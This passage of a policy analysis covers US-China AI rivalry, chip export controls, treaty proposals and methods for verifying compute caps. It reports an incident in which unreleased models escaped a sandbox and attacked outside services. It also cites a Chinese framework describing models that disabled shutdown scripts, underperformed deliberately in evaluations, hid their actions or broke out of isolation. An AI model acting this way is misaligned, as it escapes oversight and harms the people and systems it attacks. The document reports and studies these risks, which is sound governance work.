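- total shipments of the product to China and Macau must not exceed half of what American customers have received;
- an independent laboratory in the United States must check samples of the chips;
- the buyer must screen its own customers, and the exporter must list remote users from China and several other countries, including Russia and Iran.

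The laboratory check also raises revenue. The chips would presumably have to enter the United States for testing and incur a 25 percent tariff, according to the legal journal article *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026).

The easier terms apply only to users inside China and Macau. Chinese-owned companies elsewhere still face a presumption of denial, and in May the Bureau reminded exporters that such companies need a licence anywhere in the world, according to *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig. But a Chinese company could still rent computing time on chips owned by others. For example, the firm Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a data centre in Johor, Malaysia, according to a New York Times report cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

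The November rule targets such rentals. It took effect on the 19th, the day Trump met Xi in Shenzhen. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world if they know that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing power to Chinese companies. A client alert from the law firm Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, the regulators' measure of computing power. About 570 of the most powerful chips that the January rule allows into China would reach it.

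Owners can't avoid the threshold by spreading customers across several sites, because the Bureau counts linked data centres together. The rule also applies to owners who later start renting existing chips to Chinese companies. Data centres that already served such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. Exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand now need licences too, with an exception for qualifying American-owned buyers.

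Moonshot AI usually leaves six months between major models. People familiar with the matter told reporters in late November that the company expects that gap to grow to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. Z.AI, another leading Chinese developer, had planned to release GLM-5.5 in November. The model is late partly because American companies have become better at blocking distillation, and the chip rule could delay it until 2027. Data centres in Asia have started looking for American customers to replace Chinese ones. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* reports similar pressure across the industry.

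These are early forecasts, mostly from unnamed people, and Chinese developers have found ways around earlier shortages. On 23 November Z.AI released GLM-5.4, built on a model with 750 billion parameters. The company says a new design lets the model match others about three or four times its size.

### Leverage and irritant

The controls could serve as leverage because Beijing wants them loosened. A president can also change them fast. The Bureau relaxed the H200 terms through a final rule without first asking for public comment, and it could relax others the same way. Sceptics fear that a president eager for a summit result could quickly trade away controls that took years to build.

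Congress could make such a trade harder. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which aims to close the rental loophole, by 369 votes to 22, according to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift*. Harding counted several other bills that would limit sales of high-end chips or stop smuggling. In early December, The Washington Sun reported that lawmakers were considering stricter chip controls as part of the annual defence bill. If Congress writes the limits into law, they would protect the lead but still annoy Beijing, and Trump would have less to offer Xi in a deal.

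The leverage already looks weaker than its supporters assume. By May the United States had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy the H200, but Nvidia was still seeking the Chinese government's approval to sell it. In November Bessent described a "paucity of orders" and said that the Chinese were trying to build their own chips, according to AsiaOne. The Boeing order also ran into trouble, because China reportedly feared depending on American support that Washington could later cut off. If China worries this much about depending on the United States, it won't make large concessions to buy more American technology.

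American estimates of how long the leverage will last also differ. Bessent thinks Chinese chipmakers are "probably many years behind". Harding quotes analysts who say the United States has 24 to 36 months to prepare for a Chinese AI industry that no longer lacks computing power. If those analysts are right, the leverage will be mostly gone by 2029. That would be a reason to use it soon, which Harding rejects, but also a reason to tighten the controls while they still work.

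China is also building leverage through export controls. On 16 October, three weeks after the Washington summit, it proposed controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters, AsiaOne reported. The draft would restrict deploying certain models overseas but would still let foreigners use them through a website or app. It exempts technology that developers have already made public. The commerce ministry said most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one purpose of the controls was to prevent misuse. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to the newsletter ChinaTalk.

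This gives Beijing little leverage for now because public technology is exempt, but the final rules could let Beijing withhold a future model that foreigners want. Washington, by contrast, used its November rule to formally remove a Biden-era control on exporting model weights (a model's trained parameters). The Trump administration had never enforced that control.

### How big the lead is

The German broadcaster DW wrote in summer 2026 that China had gone from up to five years behind the United States to a few months behind. More precise estimates depend on how the gap is measured. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and found it about eight months behind the frontier. DeepSeek's own technical paper put the gap at three to six months. The Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*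 considers that broadly consistent with estimates of about seven months. In *America and China*, published in November in the Hoover Institution's Freedom Frequency, the writer Dan Wang put the American lead at six to nine months and the advantage in computing capacity at about seven to one.

Benchmark scores suggest a much narrower gap. Bloomberg Intelligence measured a 3 percent difference in October, the lowest on record, according to China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). In July, Moonshot published its Kimi K3 model's results on 35 tests. The model beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026) by the blogger scaling01. Moonshot chose which tests to publish, so this comparison probably makes Kimi look stronger than it is.

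A 3 percent gap and an eight-month gap can both be real, because a rival that is months behind may trail by only a few points when the best models approach the maximum score on a test. CAISI also compared only publicly released models. American laboratories sometimes hold back their strongest models, as Anthropic did with Mythos, so the lead inside the laboratories is probably longer than the public one.

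The best current estimate of the American lead in released models seems to be six to nine months. The Council on Foreign Relations article adds that the gap may be widening, because American companies use AI to speed up the development of their next models. If so, the argument for keeping the lead first is considerably stronger. A small advantage today could grow by itself, and the United States would give up more than it seemed to by accepting an agreement that interrupted that growth.

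### Three replies

A lead does not prevent accidents. If an American laboratory lost control of an agent, being ahead of DeepSeek would not help. The laboratory would probably be the first to face that kind of failure, with no one else's experience to learn from. The lead also would not stop a Chinese laboratory from making the same mistake eight months later. Scarce chips might make that more likely, since a company short of computing power has less for safety tests as well as training.

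Defenders of the lead can answer that delaying an accident gives the world more time to prepare. The extra time helps with software flaws, which the banks could repair before others had a model like Mythos. It helps much less with an engineered pathogen, because a country can't develop and stockpile a vaccine in eight months against something it has not seen.

The second reply is that such a small lead provides little extra time. Three months of extra testing would use up a third to a half of a six-to-nine-month lead. American companies also compete with each other. In May, Bessent expected Google and OpenAI to make leaps similar to Mythos, and a company with American rivals that close has little time to spare, however far behind Chinese companies are.

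The American lead improves safety only if someone uses part of it to take precautions. Anthropic did so when it withheld Mythos. But Trump resists limits in order to keep the lead, and a government that counts every delay as a loss won't encourage companies to use the lead this way.

Finally, chip controls may remove Beijing's reason to cooperate. If Chinese leaders expect Washington to tighten the controls whatever they do, they have no reason to think a safety promise would loosen them, and they may prefer to wait until their own chipmakers catch up. The evidence from November is mixed, because the presidents still discussed AI but the planned round of the dialogue may not have taken place.

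The argument for chip controls is stronger than the argument against talks, because there is little evidence so far that talks endanger the lead. None of the AI understandings of 2026 loosened a chip limit. The January H200 rule did, but it came four months before the presidents agreed to hold AI talks. Reuters reported during the Beijing summit that about ten Chinese buyers had been cleared, which gives sceptics of talks some support. But the administration imposed its toughest rule of the year in the week of the Shenzhen summit.

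### Evidence that would settle the dispute

The first real test comes after the mid-February deadline for data centres. If the rental rule works, the time between major Chinese releases should lengthen during 2027, and a new CAISI evaluation should show a gap clearly larger than eight months. If Moonshot and Z.AI keep their usual pace with smaller, more efficient models, the controls will have gained less time than their supporters expect.

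If the lead grew, the way American companies used it would help test the claim that American safety rests on staying ahead. Longer testing before release, or giving more models to defenders first, would support the claim. If testing times stayed the same, the companies would be using the lead to compete and not to improve safety.

The sceptics' fear about concessions can also be tested, because chip rules are public. It would prove correct if Washington eased a limit within months of a Chinese safety promise that nobody could check, and wrong if the safety talks continued through 2027 with every chip rule still in force.

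Evidence of actual harm is the hardest to get. Investigators would need to trace a serious attack to a Chinese open-weight model and then establish whether American defenders had already fixed the weakness with a better American model. A few such cases would be better evidence about the value of an eight-month lead than any benchmark.

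## The case for binding limits and how they could be checked

Comparing best practices and keeping an American lead both leave laboratories free to build whatever they can. Other writers think the United States and China must set binding limits on the most dangerous kinds of development, with checks strong enough that neither has to trust the other.

The best recent evidence for binding limits is an accident in July 2026. According to the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, a group of unreleased OpenAI models broke out of a sandbox, took over one of the company's computing clusters and attacked outside services, including Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion and reported it to law enforcement days before OpenAI linked it to its own tests, according to Fortune (2026). The incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed on two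 months later could not have helped during those days, because a government cannot send a warning about an escape that the developer has not noticed.

The same month, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked Washington to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI research, in which AI systems help design their successors. In September Anthropic's chief executive went further, warning in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents with the same faults could take over the entire internet. He thinks an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the danger. The four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours, according to Berkowitz's *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026). But a company or country that slows down alone risks losing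 ground to less cautious rivals.

### From a petition to a draft treaty

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, published a one-sentence call to prohibit the development of superintelligence. The call used the word in its research sense, not as the White House's name for AI in general. The ban would last until scientists broadly agree that the work can be done safely and under control, and the public strongly supports doing it. More than 50,000 people have signed, according to AI Safety Newsletter. The first signatories included the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, the right-wing broadcaster Steve Bannon and Barack Obama's national security advisor Susan Rice (Hardin 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*).

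The statement has no threshold, inspector or penalty, so it gives the two governments little to negotiate over. Chinese and Western scientists have proposed more specific red lines in unofficial dialogues. The most detailed legal text comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that has long warned of human extinction from AI. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, measure a training run by the total number of arithmetic operations it takes. Their treaty would impose four main rules:

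- no training run above 10²⁴ operations;
- official approval and monitoring of runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations;
- no cluster larger than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or their equivalent, outside monitored sites;
- no research that advances AI towards superintelligence or makes the treaty harder to verify.

Training DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, so the first rule would stop anyone from training another model on that scale. People could keep using existing models.

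The United States and China would be the first members of an executive council that governs the treaty. A technical body would coordinate inspections, and each country would also check the other through its own intelligence agencies. Members would respond to a violation with diplomacy and sanctions, and if those failed, they could disrupt the offender's AI projects. The halt could last for decades, until researchers had a record of reliably aligning AI systems with their makers' aims.

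The argument that both states might accept binding limits starts from the risk of extinction, which many experts put at around 10 percent. Scher and colleagues expect that if only the United States paused, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. A pause by both countries without the rest of the world might provide a couple of years. They admit that the United States would lose its lead under their treaty and that neither government is worried enough to sign today, so their staged plan would begin with transparency and confidence-building measures. The reasoning is sound if leaders believe the 10 percent estimate, but a president who thinks the danger is remote would see only the disadvantages.

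Before the recent alarm, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) had already combined a limit on computing power with principles from the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties.

### Milder limits

Most of the proposals from 2026 would slow AI development without stopping it. Under Amodei's three-step plan, each frontier company would first give outside evaluators, such as METR, the kind of access its own employees have, which Anthropic has already committed to doing. Companies in democracies would then agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones as far as verification allows.

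IFP would make the limits conditional. Experts would decide in advance which kinds of automated research are too dangerous, and a company that crossed a threshold would have incentives to move staff and computing power into safety research or into deploying existing AI more widely. A 2026 post on the blog Continuations suggests a much cruder US-China cap on the gigawatts of new data centres. Power capacity is easier to count than research, but such a cap would also hold back hospitals and banks that want to run existing models.

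AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* considers starting with domestic limits, with the expectation that they would also slow Chinese companies, which would have weaker American models to work from. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, proposes shared warning signs and enforceable brakes, arguing that each side will hold back only if it is confident that the other is also constrained.

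The terms also have to be fair enough for Beijing to accept. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, expects China to reject any deal that leaves it permanently in second place. He wants Washington to be ready to threaten to throttle trade to bring about a mutual deal. Like the leverage from chip controls, this threat would probably weaken with time.

### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

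In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google CEO Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang expect fear to restrain states without a treaty. They argue that a state building superintelligence could lose control of it and endanger everyone, or keep control and dominate everyone else. Other powers would therefore disable the project before it succeeded, and a government that expects this has little reason to start. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

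MAIM would limit only bids for overwhelming superiority, and each state would enforce the limit itself. MIRI's *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes sabotage escalating from cyberattacks and model poisoning to destroying data centres or chip plants. Precedents for such sabotage include US-Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear programme and Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's, but neither target could retaliate as China or the United States could.

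Deterrence is stable only if each side can see what the other is building and has the means to stop it. It therefore needs much of the same information as a treaty, but states would have to get it by spying. From outside, a commercial training run looks much like a dangerous one, and a wrong guess could lead to an attack on a harmless data centre. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) favours deterrence over a race but warns that if projects became well protected against hackers and saboteurs, only the threat of a missile strike would be left, and the situation would be dangerously unstable.

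Both approaches rely on threats for enforcement. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) points out that no inspection system can physically prevent a violation. Inspections therefore have to be backed by a threat, such as blocked chip sales or sanctions. The MIRI treaty allows sabotage as a last resort. Its advantage over MAIM is that the parties would first have agreed on what counts as a violation and had a chance to inspect.

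### Why a cap on computing power requires chip tracking

Treaty drafters choose computing power because they can count it. The total for a training run is the number of chips, times the operations each can do per second, times the share of that speed the chips reach in practice, times the number of seconds. Take 50,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations per second, which is roughly the speed of an H100. They run at 40 percent of that speed for 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds:

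50,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations

This is about 160 times the limit in the MIRI treaty, and the cluster would pass that limit in 14 hours. With half the chips, the same run would take 180 days, so an inspector who only looks for very large sites, or who visits once a year, can't tell whether a country has kept to the cap. Inspectors need to know where the chips are and what they have done over many months. The same arithmetic probably explains the 16-chip allowance, since 16 such chips at 40 percent use would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ operations.

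Better algorithms weaken a fixed cap. Scher and colleagues cite estimates that the number of operations needed for a given level of ability falls to a third each year. If this continues, in two years about 5,600 chips running for 90 days could match what 50,000 chips do in that time now. The treaty would have to keep lowering its cap or stop the research that makes training more efficient. The MIRI draft therefore restricts research as well as chips.

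A cheater could also divide the 50,000 chips among ten ordinary-looking sites connected over long-distance networks. If the slower links halved the chips' average use to 20 percent, the run would take 180 days instead of 90. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, consider such distributed training a serious difficulty because a ban on large runs would push cheaters towards it.

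### How the checks would work

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into two tasks. Inspectors have to confirm that declared uses of large-scale computing comply with the rules, and that no undeclared uses exist.

Each government declares its large clusters, their owners and their planned training runs. Inspectors compare the declaration with the records of the few companies that advanced chips depend on. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, three firms make the fast memory they need, and the Dutch company ASML alone builds the most advanced lithography machines.

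*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes a way to check a chip's location. A trusted server sends the chip a coded question and times the reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, a reply within two milliseconds proves that the chip is within 300 kilometres of the server. This is harder to fake than a GPS position.

Inspectors visit the data centres, count the chips and install tamper-proof cameras, power sensors and devices that copy network traffic. They can then tell whether a site is training a model or only running finished ones (inference).

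To let inspectors confirm a training run, the laboratory saves snapshots of the model throughout training, along with the data and code used between them. It gives the inspectors a digital fingerprint of each file so they can detect later changes. The inspectors pick segments of the run at random, and a small computing cluster that both countries have secured reruns them to check that each snapshot leads to the next. Only the result leaves the building, so the inspectors never hold the model. They could test the finished model for dangerous abilities in the same way.

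If 5 percent of the record were false, rerunning 60 randomly chosen segments would expose at least one false segment about 95 percent of the time. If each segment covered one minute of the 50,000-chip example, a secured cluster of 1,000 chips working at the same efficiency would take about 50 hours to rerun all 60.

This proves that the declared run took place, but a second run could have shared the same chips. Inspectors must therefore add up the declared work and compare it with what the chips could have done. Small errors in this comparison matter. If the operator claimed to use 30 percent of the chips' capacity but actually used 40 percent, the undeclared work would amount to 3.9 × 10²⁵ operations over 90 days, or 39 times the MIRI limit. Baker and colleagues list estimating how efficiently a cluster can run as one of the main unsolved problems.

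### Which checks work today

In the newest experiments, reported in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026), researchers recorded the power draw of a single Nvidia H200 with a probe while it ran 17 open-weight language models and 25 programs unrelated to AI. Using 930 five-second recordings, they trained software to distinguish training, inference and other work with 97 percent accuracy, even on models it had not seen. They then disguised training as inference in four ways. A detector built to resist such disguises caught at least 99 percent of the training under three of them but did worse on the fourth.

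*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) describes software that learns only the current pattern of the declared work and raises an alarm at anything else, so inspectors don't need to guess how someone might cheat. An operator could still defeat it by secretly training a model while the inspectors make their reference recording.

Methods for proving exactly what a run did are less advanced. *OVIG* (2026), a paper on checking outsourced training, explains why. Large clusters rarely produce bit-for-bit identical results twice, so a rerun must tolerate small differences that a cheater might exploit. Zero-knowledge proofs, which establish that a claim is true without revealing the data behind it, still require too much computation for routine training of large models. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a gateway that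 would record a cluster's traffic for both sides to check later. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) ranks 20 mechanisms by feasibility and finds that those a treaty would need most are still in research and development.

| Check | State of development | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Production and sales records | Usable now | Records often show who owns a chip but not where it is |
| Satellite images | Usable now for sites above about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100s | Smaller sites may look like ordinary buildings |
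| Whistleblowers, interviews and spying | Usable now, according to Baker and colleagues | Results depend on who talks and who lies well |
| Timing a chip's replies | Possible with existing technology, but export officials do not yet use it | A chip outside the register never receives the question |
| Power measurement | Tested on a single chip | Data centres run thousands of chips at once |
| Network recording | Design stage | Both sides must trust the device |
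| Rerunning parts of a training run | Research stage | Reruns do not match exactly |
| Meters and off-switches inside chips | Research stage | Existing chips lack them |

In *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, Choussat and Khoja (2026) of the Center for AI Safety argue that governments need not wait for any of this technology. They propose "whole-lab inspection", in which American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's laboratories and could read internal messages, work logs, code and records of computing use. Most AI companies already keep such records. Inspectors could also enforce limits that a cap on operations does not cover, such as how long AI agents may work on research without supervision. They compare these inspectors to those who counted nuclear warheads on American and Russian bases.

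The comparison is only partly right, because inspectors can count warheads. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes that experts have no equivalent way to measure whether an AI system will cause harm. A model could comply with a perfectly verified size cap and still be unsafe.

### Intrusion

The checks governments could use first are also the most intrusive. Choussat and Khoja reply that whole-lab inspection would reveal little that rivals can't already steal, because staff change jobs, publish research and share breakthroughs on company chat, and because state hackers are skilled. This is unlikely to persuade Washington, where letting Chinese inspectors read the code would look like surrender. The American companies are ahead, so they have more to lose, and in September US agencies accused Chinese companies of copying American models.

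Methods that protect secrets answer this objection better. A June 2025 brief from the UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers describes verification as confirming claims about a model without compromising its security or its owner's proprietary information. But most of these methods are in the lower half of the table, so for now a government must choose between exposing its laboratories and accepting weak proof. Baker and colleagues add that verification could concentrate power, since whoever controls the monitoring learns a lot about everyone's computing. They would limit verification to clusters of thousands of chips.

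### Secret sites

Hidden data centres are probably the weakest point in any cap. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines eight proposals for AI agreements and finds that they concentrate on monitoring known facilities and pay less attention to finding hidden ones. The research group Epoch AI has located sites that house only 15 percent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. It has traced 15.7 million chips to specific companies and attributes about 1.1 million of the rest to China without naming an owner. The 50,000-chip cluster in the example would need less than 5 percent of those 1.1 million.

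Defenders of a treaty correctly reply that counting chips at the factory would show how many are missing. But it would not show where they are, and China also makes its own chips, so Beijing would have to open its factories too. Koopmanschap and Barten give the better reply that if inspectors track every new chip from the factory, they have to search for hidden ones only once, when the treaty begins. Their conclusion also implies that delay would make a treaty harder to enforce, because better algorithms will let smaller and less visible sites break the rules. A cluster of 10,000 chips, at the edge of what satellites reliably detect, would need 450 days for the example run today, but 150 after a year of progress at the current rate.

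### The speed of progress

A ban on research would slow algorithmic progress, but it would be harder to check than a ban on large clusters. Scher and colleagues' proposal relies on the small number of people who can do frontier research, probably thousands or tens of thousands. Governments could interview them and protect whistleblowers. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) acknowledges that work on such methods could help evaders or be used for harm. A register of scientists would also be an obvious tool for a repressive state.

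AI is also making human researchers less important, and inspectors can't persuade an AI agent to defect. IFP cites a METR model forecasting that AI will automate more than 99 percent of AI research tasks by 2032. But automated research uses a lot of computing power, so inspectors could measure how much a laboratory devotes to its own agents. Chip monitoring therefore becomes more important as research is automated, although a simple cap on training becomes less useful.

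### Trump, Xi and the missing political will

Trump has opposed global AI regulation, and nine days before the Washington summit, *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (Forlini, 2026) reported that both he and Xi seemed uninterested in a slowdown. The summit did not produce one. China's foreign ministry called Amodei's proposal "fearmongering" (Leicht and Singer, 2026, *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*). Global Times' *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026) claimed that the American companies wanted to keep their market dominance, and pointed out that they were still expanding their computing power and preparing to go public.

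Leicht and Singer think Beijing's answer reflects the rivalry more than a settled position, and that it could change once Chinese companies see dangerous behaviour in their own models. Some Chinese analysts already take the idea seriously. A centre at Fudan University in Shanghai noted that Anthropic had described a pause that would be conditional, verified and simultaneous in several countries, which makes both American and Chinese participation essential.

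An accident could change minds in Washington or Beijing faster than any argument, but a treaty written in a panic would depend on whatever checks already existed. IFP therefore recommends preparing them now, through steps that do not require Trump to accept a limit. It wants CAISI to lead a consortium with industry to build test facilities and one fully verifiable data centre. American officials would also use the SI Dialogue to draft guidelines with China for periods of very rapid progress and to prepare verification measures.

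Verification could also start with chip export controls. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) recommends checks that would catch smuggled chips now and could later help verify an international agreement. The United States has reasons to fund these checks even without an agreement. However, China would first encounter them as a way to keep chips out of the country, and might refuse to accept them in a treaty.

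## What China wants from AI governance and which safety commitments it has made

None of these plans can work without China, which had publicly set out its position on AI governance before its first official talks with the US. Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023 at a forum for China's Belt and Road investment programme, according to *new report on the state of ai safety in china*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. Four of its ideas still recur in Chinese statements: people must keep control of AI, the United Nations should lead in governing it, every country has a right to develop it, and no bloc should shut other countries out.

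### Beijing's position

In the Initiative, China calls for AI that people can review, monitor and trace, and that always stays under human control. It supports talks within the UN on an international institution to govern AI, with a larger voice for developing countries. It opposes exclusive groups that hold back other countries' AI, and the use of technological monopolies to disrupt supply chains. The text does not name the United States, but Washington had been restricting chip sales to China for a year when the Initiative was published.

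China published a longer Global AI Governance Action Plan in July 2025 at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, the country's main AI event. Its 13 points cover computing power, data, open source and energy use as well as risk testing, information about threats and emergency response. At the same conference, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. *AI Safety in China #23*, by the Beijing-based social enterprise Concordia AI, reports that Xi repeated the proposal at that autumn's APEC summit and said the body would promote collaboration on development strategies, rules and technical standards.

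Xi himself opened the Shanghai conference in July 2026. According to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), he said AI should "always remain under human control" and told the authorities to watch for risks both in the technology itself and from its use. Safety was the second of his speech's four points, after open cooperation and innovation.

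The new organisation was founded in Shanghai this year. Beijing presents it as an open platform that responds to the wishes of poorer countries. A Straits Times headline about an invitation to Singapore, apparently to join this organisation, used the phrase "China-led AI bloc". Beijing opposes blocs but evidently accepts one that it leads and anyone may join.

The Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, argued for a right to development in November. In *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (2026), an essay on the challenges of global AI governance, Qing Yuan cites World Bank figures that give a few developed countries 87 percent of large models and 91 percent of the industry's venture capital. The figure for models probably rests on older or broader data. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) reports that Stanford University counted 50 notable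 American models and 30 Chinese ones released in 2025, and China counts itself as a developing country. Beijing is speaking for countries with little AI while competing to lead the field.

A leading role for the UN also seems hard to combine with a private channel to the White House, especially since Kratsios has rejected global governance outright. Fudan University's *Prospects for the AI agenda at the 2026 China-US summit in Beijing* (2026) resolves this by assigning crisis communication, military AI, misuse and emergency response to the two governments, and fair access to AI to multilateral bodies. Under that division, Beijing could sign a detailed protocol with Washington without giving up anything it advocates at the UN.

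The same Fudan centre is less accommodating about chips, which it calls the most "readily verifiable test of both sides' sincerity" in the AI dialogue. Sheehan and the Brookings paper favour keeping chips out of safety talks altogether. Their Chinese counterparts may not see chips and safety as separate subjects, partly for linguistic reasons.

### What *anquan* covers

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both safety and security. When the newsletter ChinAI translated a 2025 report by a state research institute, it used "Safety/Security" in the title. An official who promises to strengthen AI *anquan* may mean protection against models escaping human control, hackers, leaks of personal data or forbidden political content, and often means several of these at once.

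The broadest official list of AI risks is in the *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) from TC260, the national committee that drafts cybersecurity standards. The framework's list of risks inherent in AI includes models that refuse to shut down, models that output illegal information (which in China includes much political speech), and "certain countries" using export controls to cut off chips and software. Beijing therefore classifies American chip controls as an AI safety problem. Chinese delegates who raise them in a safety dialogue, as the delegation did in Geneva, are following their government's list, though Americans may think they are changing the subject.

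John Feng reports in Newsweek Japan's *「AI暴走」論、中国は共産党体制への脅威を懸念* (2026) that Beijing thinks AI could threaten the survival of Communist rule. The columnist Catherine Thorbecke argues in The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026) that Beijing's more immediate fear is people using AI to tear society apart, and that rogue agents are a more distant one.

This matters for the exchange of testing methods that Bessent has proposed. A technique that makes a model reliably refuse to explain nerve agents would also work to make it refuse to discuss the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown, and American experts who shared the technique could not control how Chinese companies used it. Tests for deception or escape carry much less of this risk, which is a reason to begin with them.

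### Law and binding rules

In *AI Policy in China* (2024), Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI sorts Chinese AI policy into layers, from binding regulations down to voluntary measures. The binding regulations have the least to do with frontier risks.

China has no general AI law. Its main regulation is the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023. Companies must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms if their public services could influence opinion. China also requires labels on AI-generated content, which Concordia AI chief executive Brian Tse discussed in *Chinese AI*, an episode of the Cognitive Revolution podcast.

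TC260 described the tests in 2024. A company builds a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering 31 risks, including subversion of state power, discrimination and breaches of privacy. Human reviewers put at least 1,000 of them to the model, and at least 90 percent of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 percent of a sample of questions it should refuse. The 31 risks do not include loss of control or help with weapons of mass destruction, which the committee mentioned only as longer-term matters to watch. A 90 percent pass mark would also be too low for those risks, because a model could pass with 100 bad answers in 1,000, and even one usable recipe for a pathogen would be too many.

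The rules for agents come closer to frontier safety. In May 2026 the internet regulator and other agencies issued guidelines that require developers to improve how they discover, block and recover from improper behaviour by agents. The guidelines list "operational loss of control" among the risks and say users should keep the final decision over an agent's autonomous actions, Reuters reported. The requirement to improve is hard to enforce without a defined standard.

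Sun Xiaobo, the foreign ministry's senior official for AI, told a UN meeting in August that China was speeding up research into broader AI legislation. On 3 November the state planning agency announced that China would speed up the legislation itself and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to a report on 凤凰网. Chinese experts have suggested provisions for such a law. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* covers a legal scholar's proposal to legislate faster and give the state power to pause AI development. That power would be stronger than anything in American federal law, but so far it is one scholar's idea.

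### Standards and the national framework

China's most detailed official text on frontier risks is a non-binding framework from TC260. TC260 has published a new edition every September since 2024, under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator.

The first edition already included a loss-of-control scenario that it said could not be ruled out, in which a future AI acquires outside resources, copies itself, becomes self-aware and competes with humans for control. The 2025 edition added the possibility of a sudden "leap" in intelligence and a principle of "trusted application, preventing loss of control". It also addressed the risk that terrorists might use AI to learn about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and proposed excluding sensitive data in those fields from training (Carnegie Endowment, 2025).

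The September 2026 edition takes the danger out of the future tense. Its drafters write that AI already shows a self-accelerating trend of recursive self-improvement, in which models help to make better models, and that people need to watch whether its speed and direction will exceed what humans can foresee and control. One passage collects examples of unexpected behaviour from "industry reports":

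- models that edited or disabled the script meant to shut them down;
- models that noticed an evaluation and deliberately performed worse, or hid what they had done;
- models that broke out of an isolated environment and intruded on real outside systems to improve a test score.

The third example fits the July escape of OpenAI's models, though the drafters name no company. They add a new category, an agent that decides on its own to launch a cyberattack while pursuing a legitimate task, which they say could cause large-scale incidents without warning.

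The drafters also acknowledge that users can remove or bypass the safeguards on open-weight models, and that the developer cannot repair every copy. They criticize closed models too, because outsiders can hardly audit safeguards that only the company understands.

The framework's only commitment on catastrophic risk, however, is to "actively study" common guidelines. It sets no threshold at which a developer must stop, and its general principles make promoting AI innovation the first priority.

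The framework is not law, but it has some force. Wen Yuheng of the China University of Political Science and Law told state television that regulators can measure companies against it, and that companies which follow it will earn more trust from users, according to *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026). Li Yangchun, whose research institute helped write the framework, described three kinds of checks meant to support it: companies assess themselves, third parties verify the results, and regulators carry out spot checks, according to *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) from 央广网, the website of China's national radio.

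In the same report, Wang Zhiwei, an official at the internet regulator's technical centre, said China still lacks routine professional testing for contaminated training data, backdoors in open-source components and the strength of a model's guardrails. This admission came in the week of the launch and means the third-party checks are partly an aspiration.

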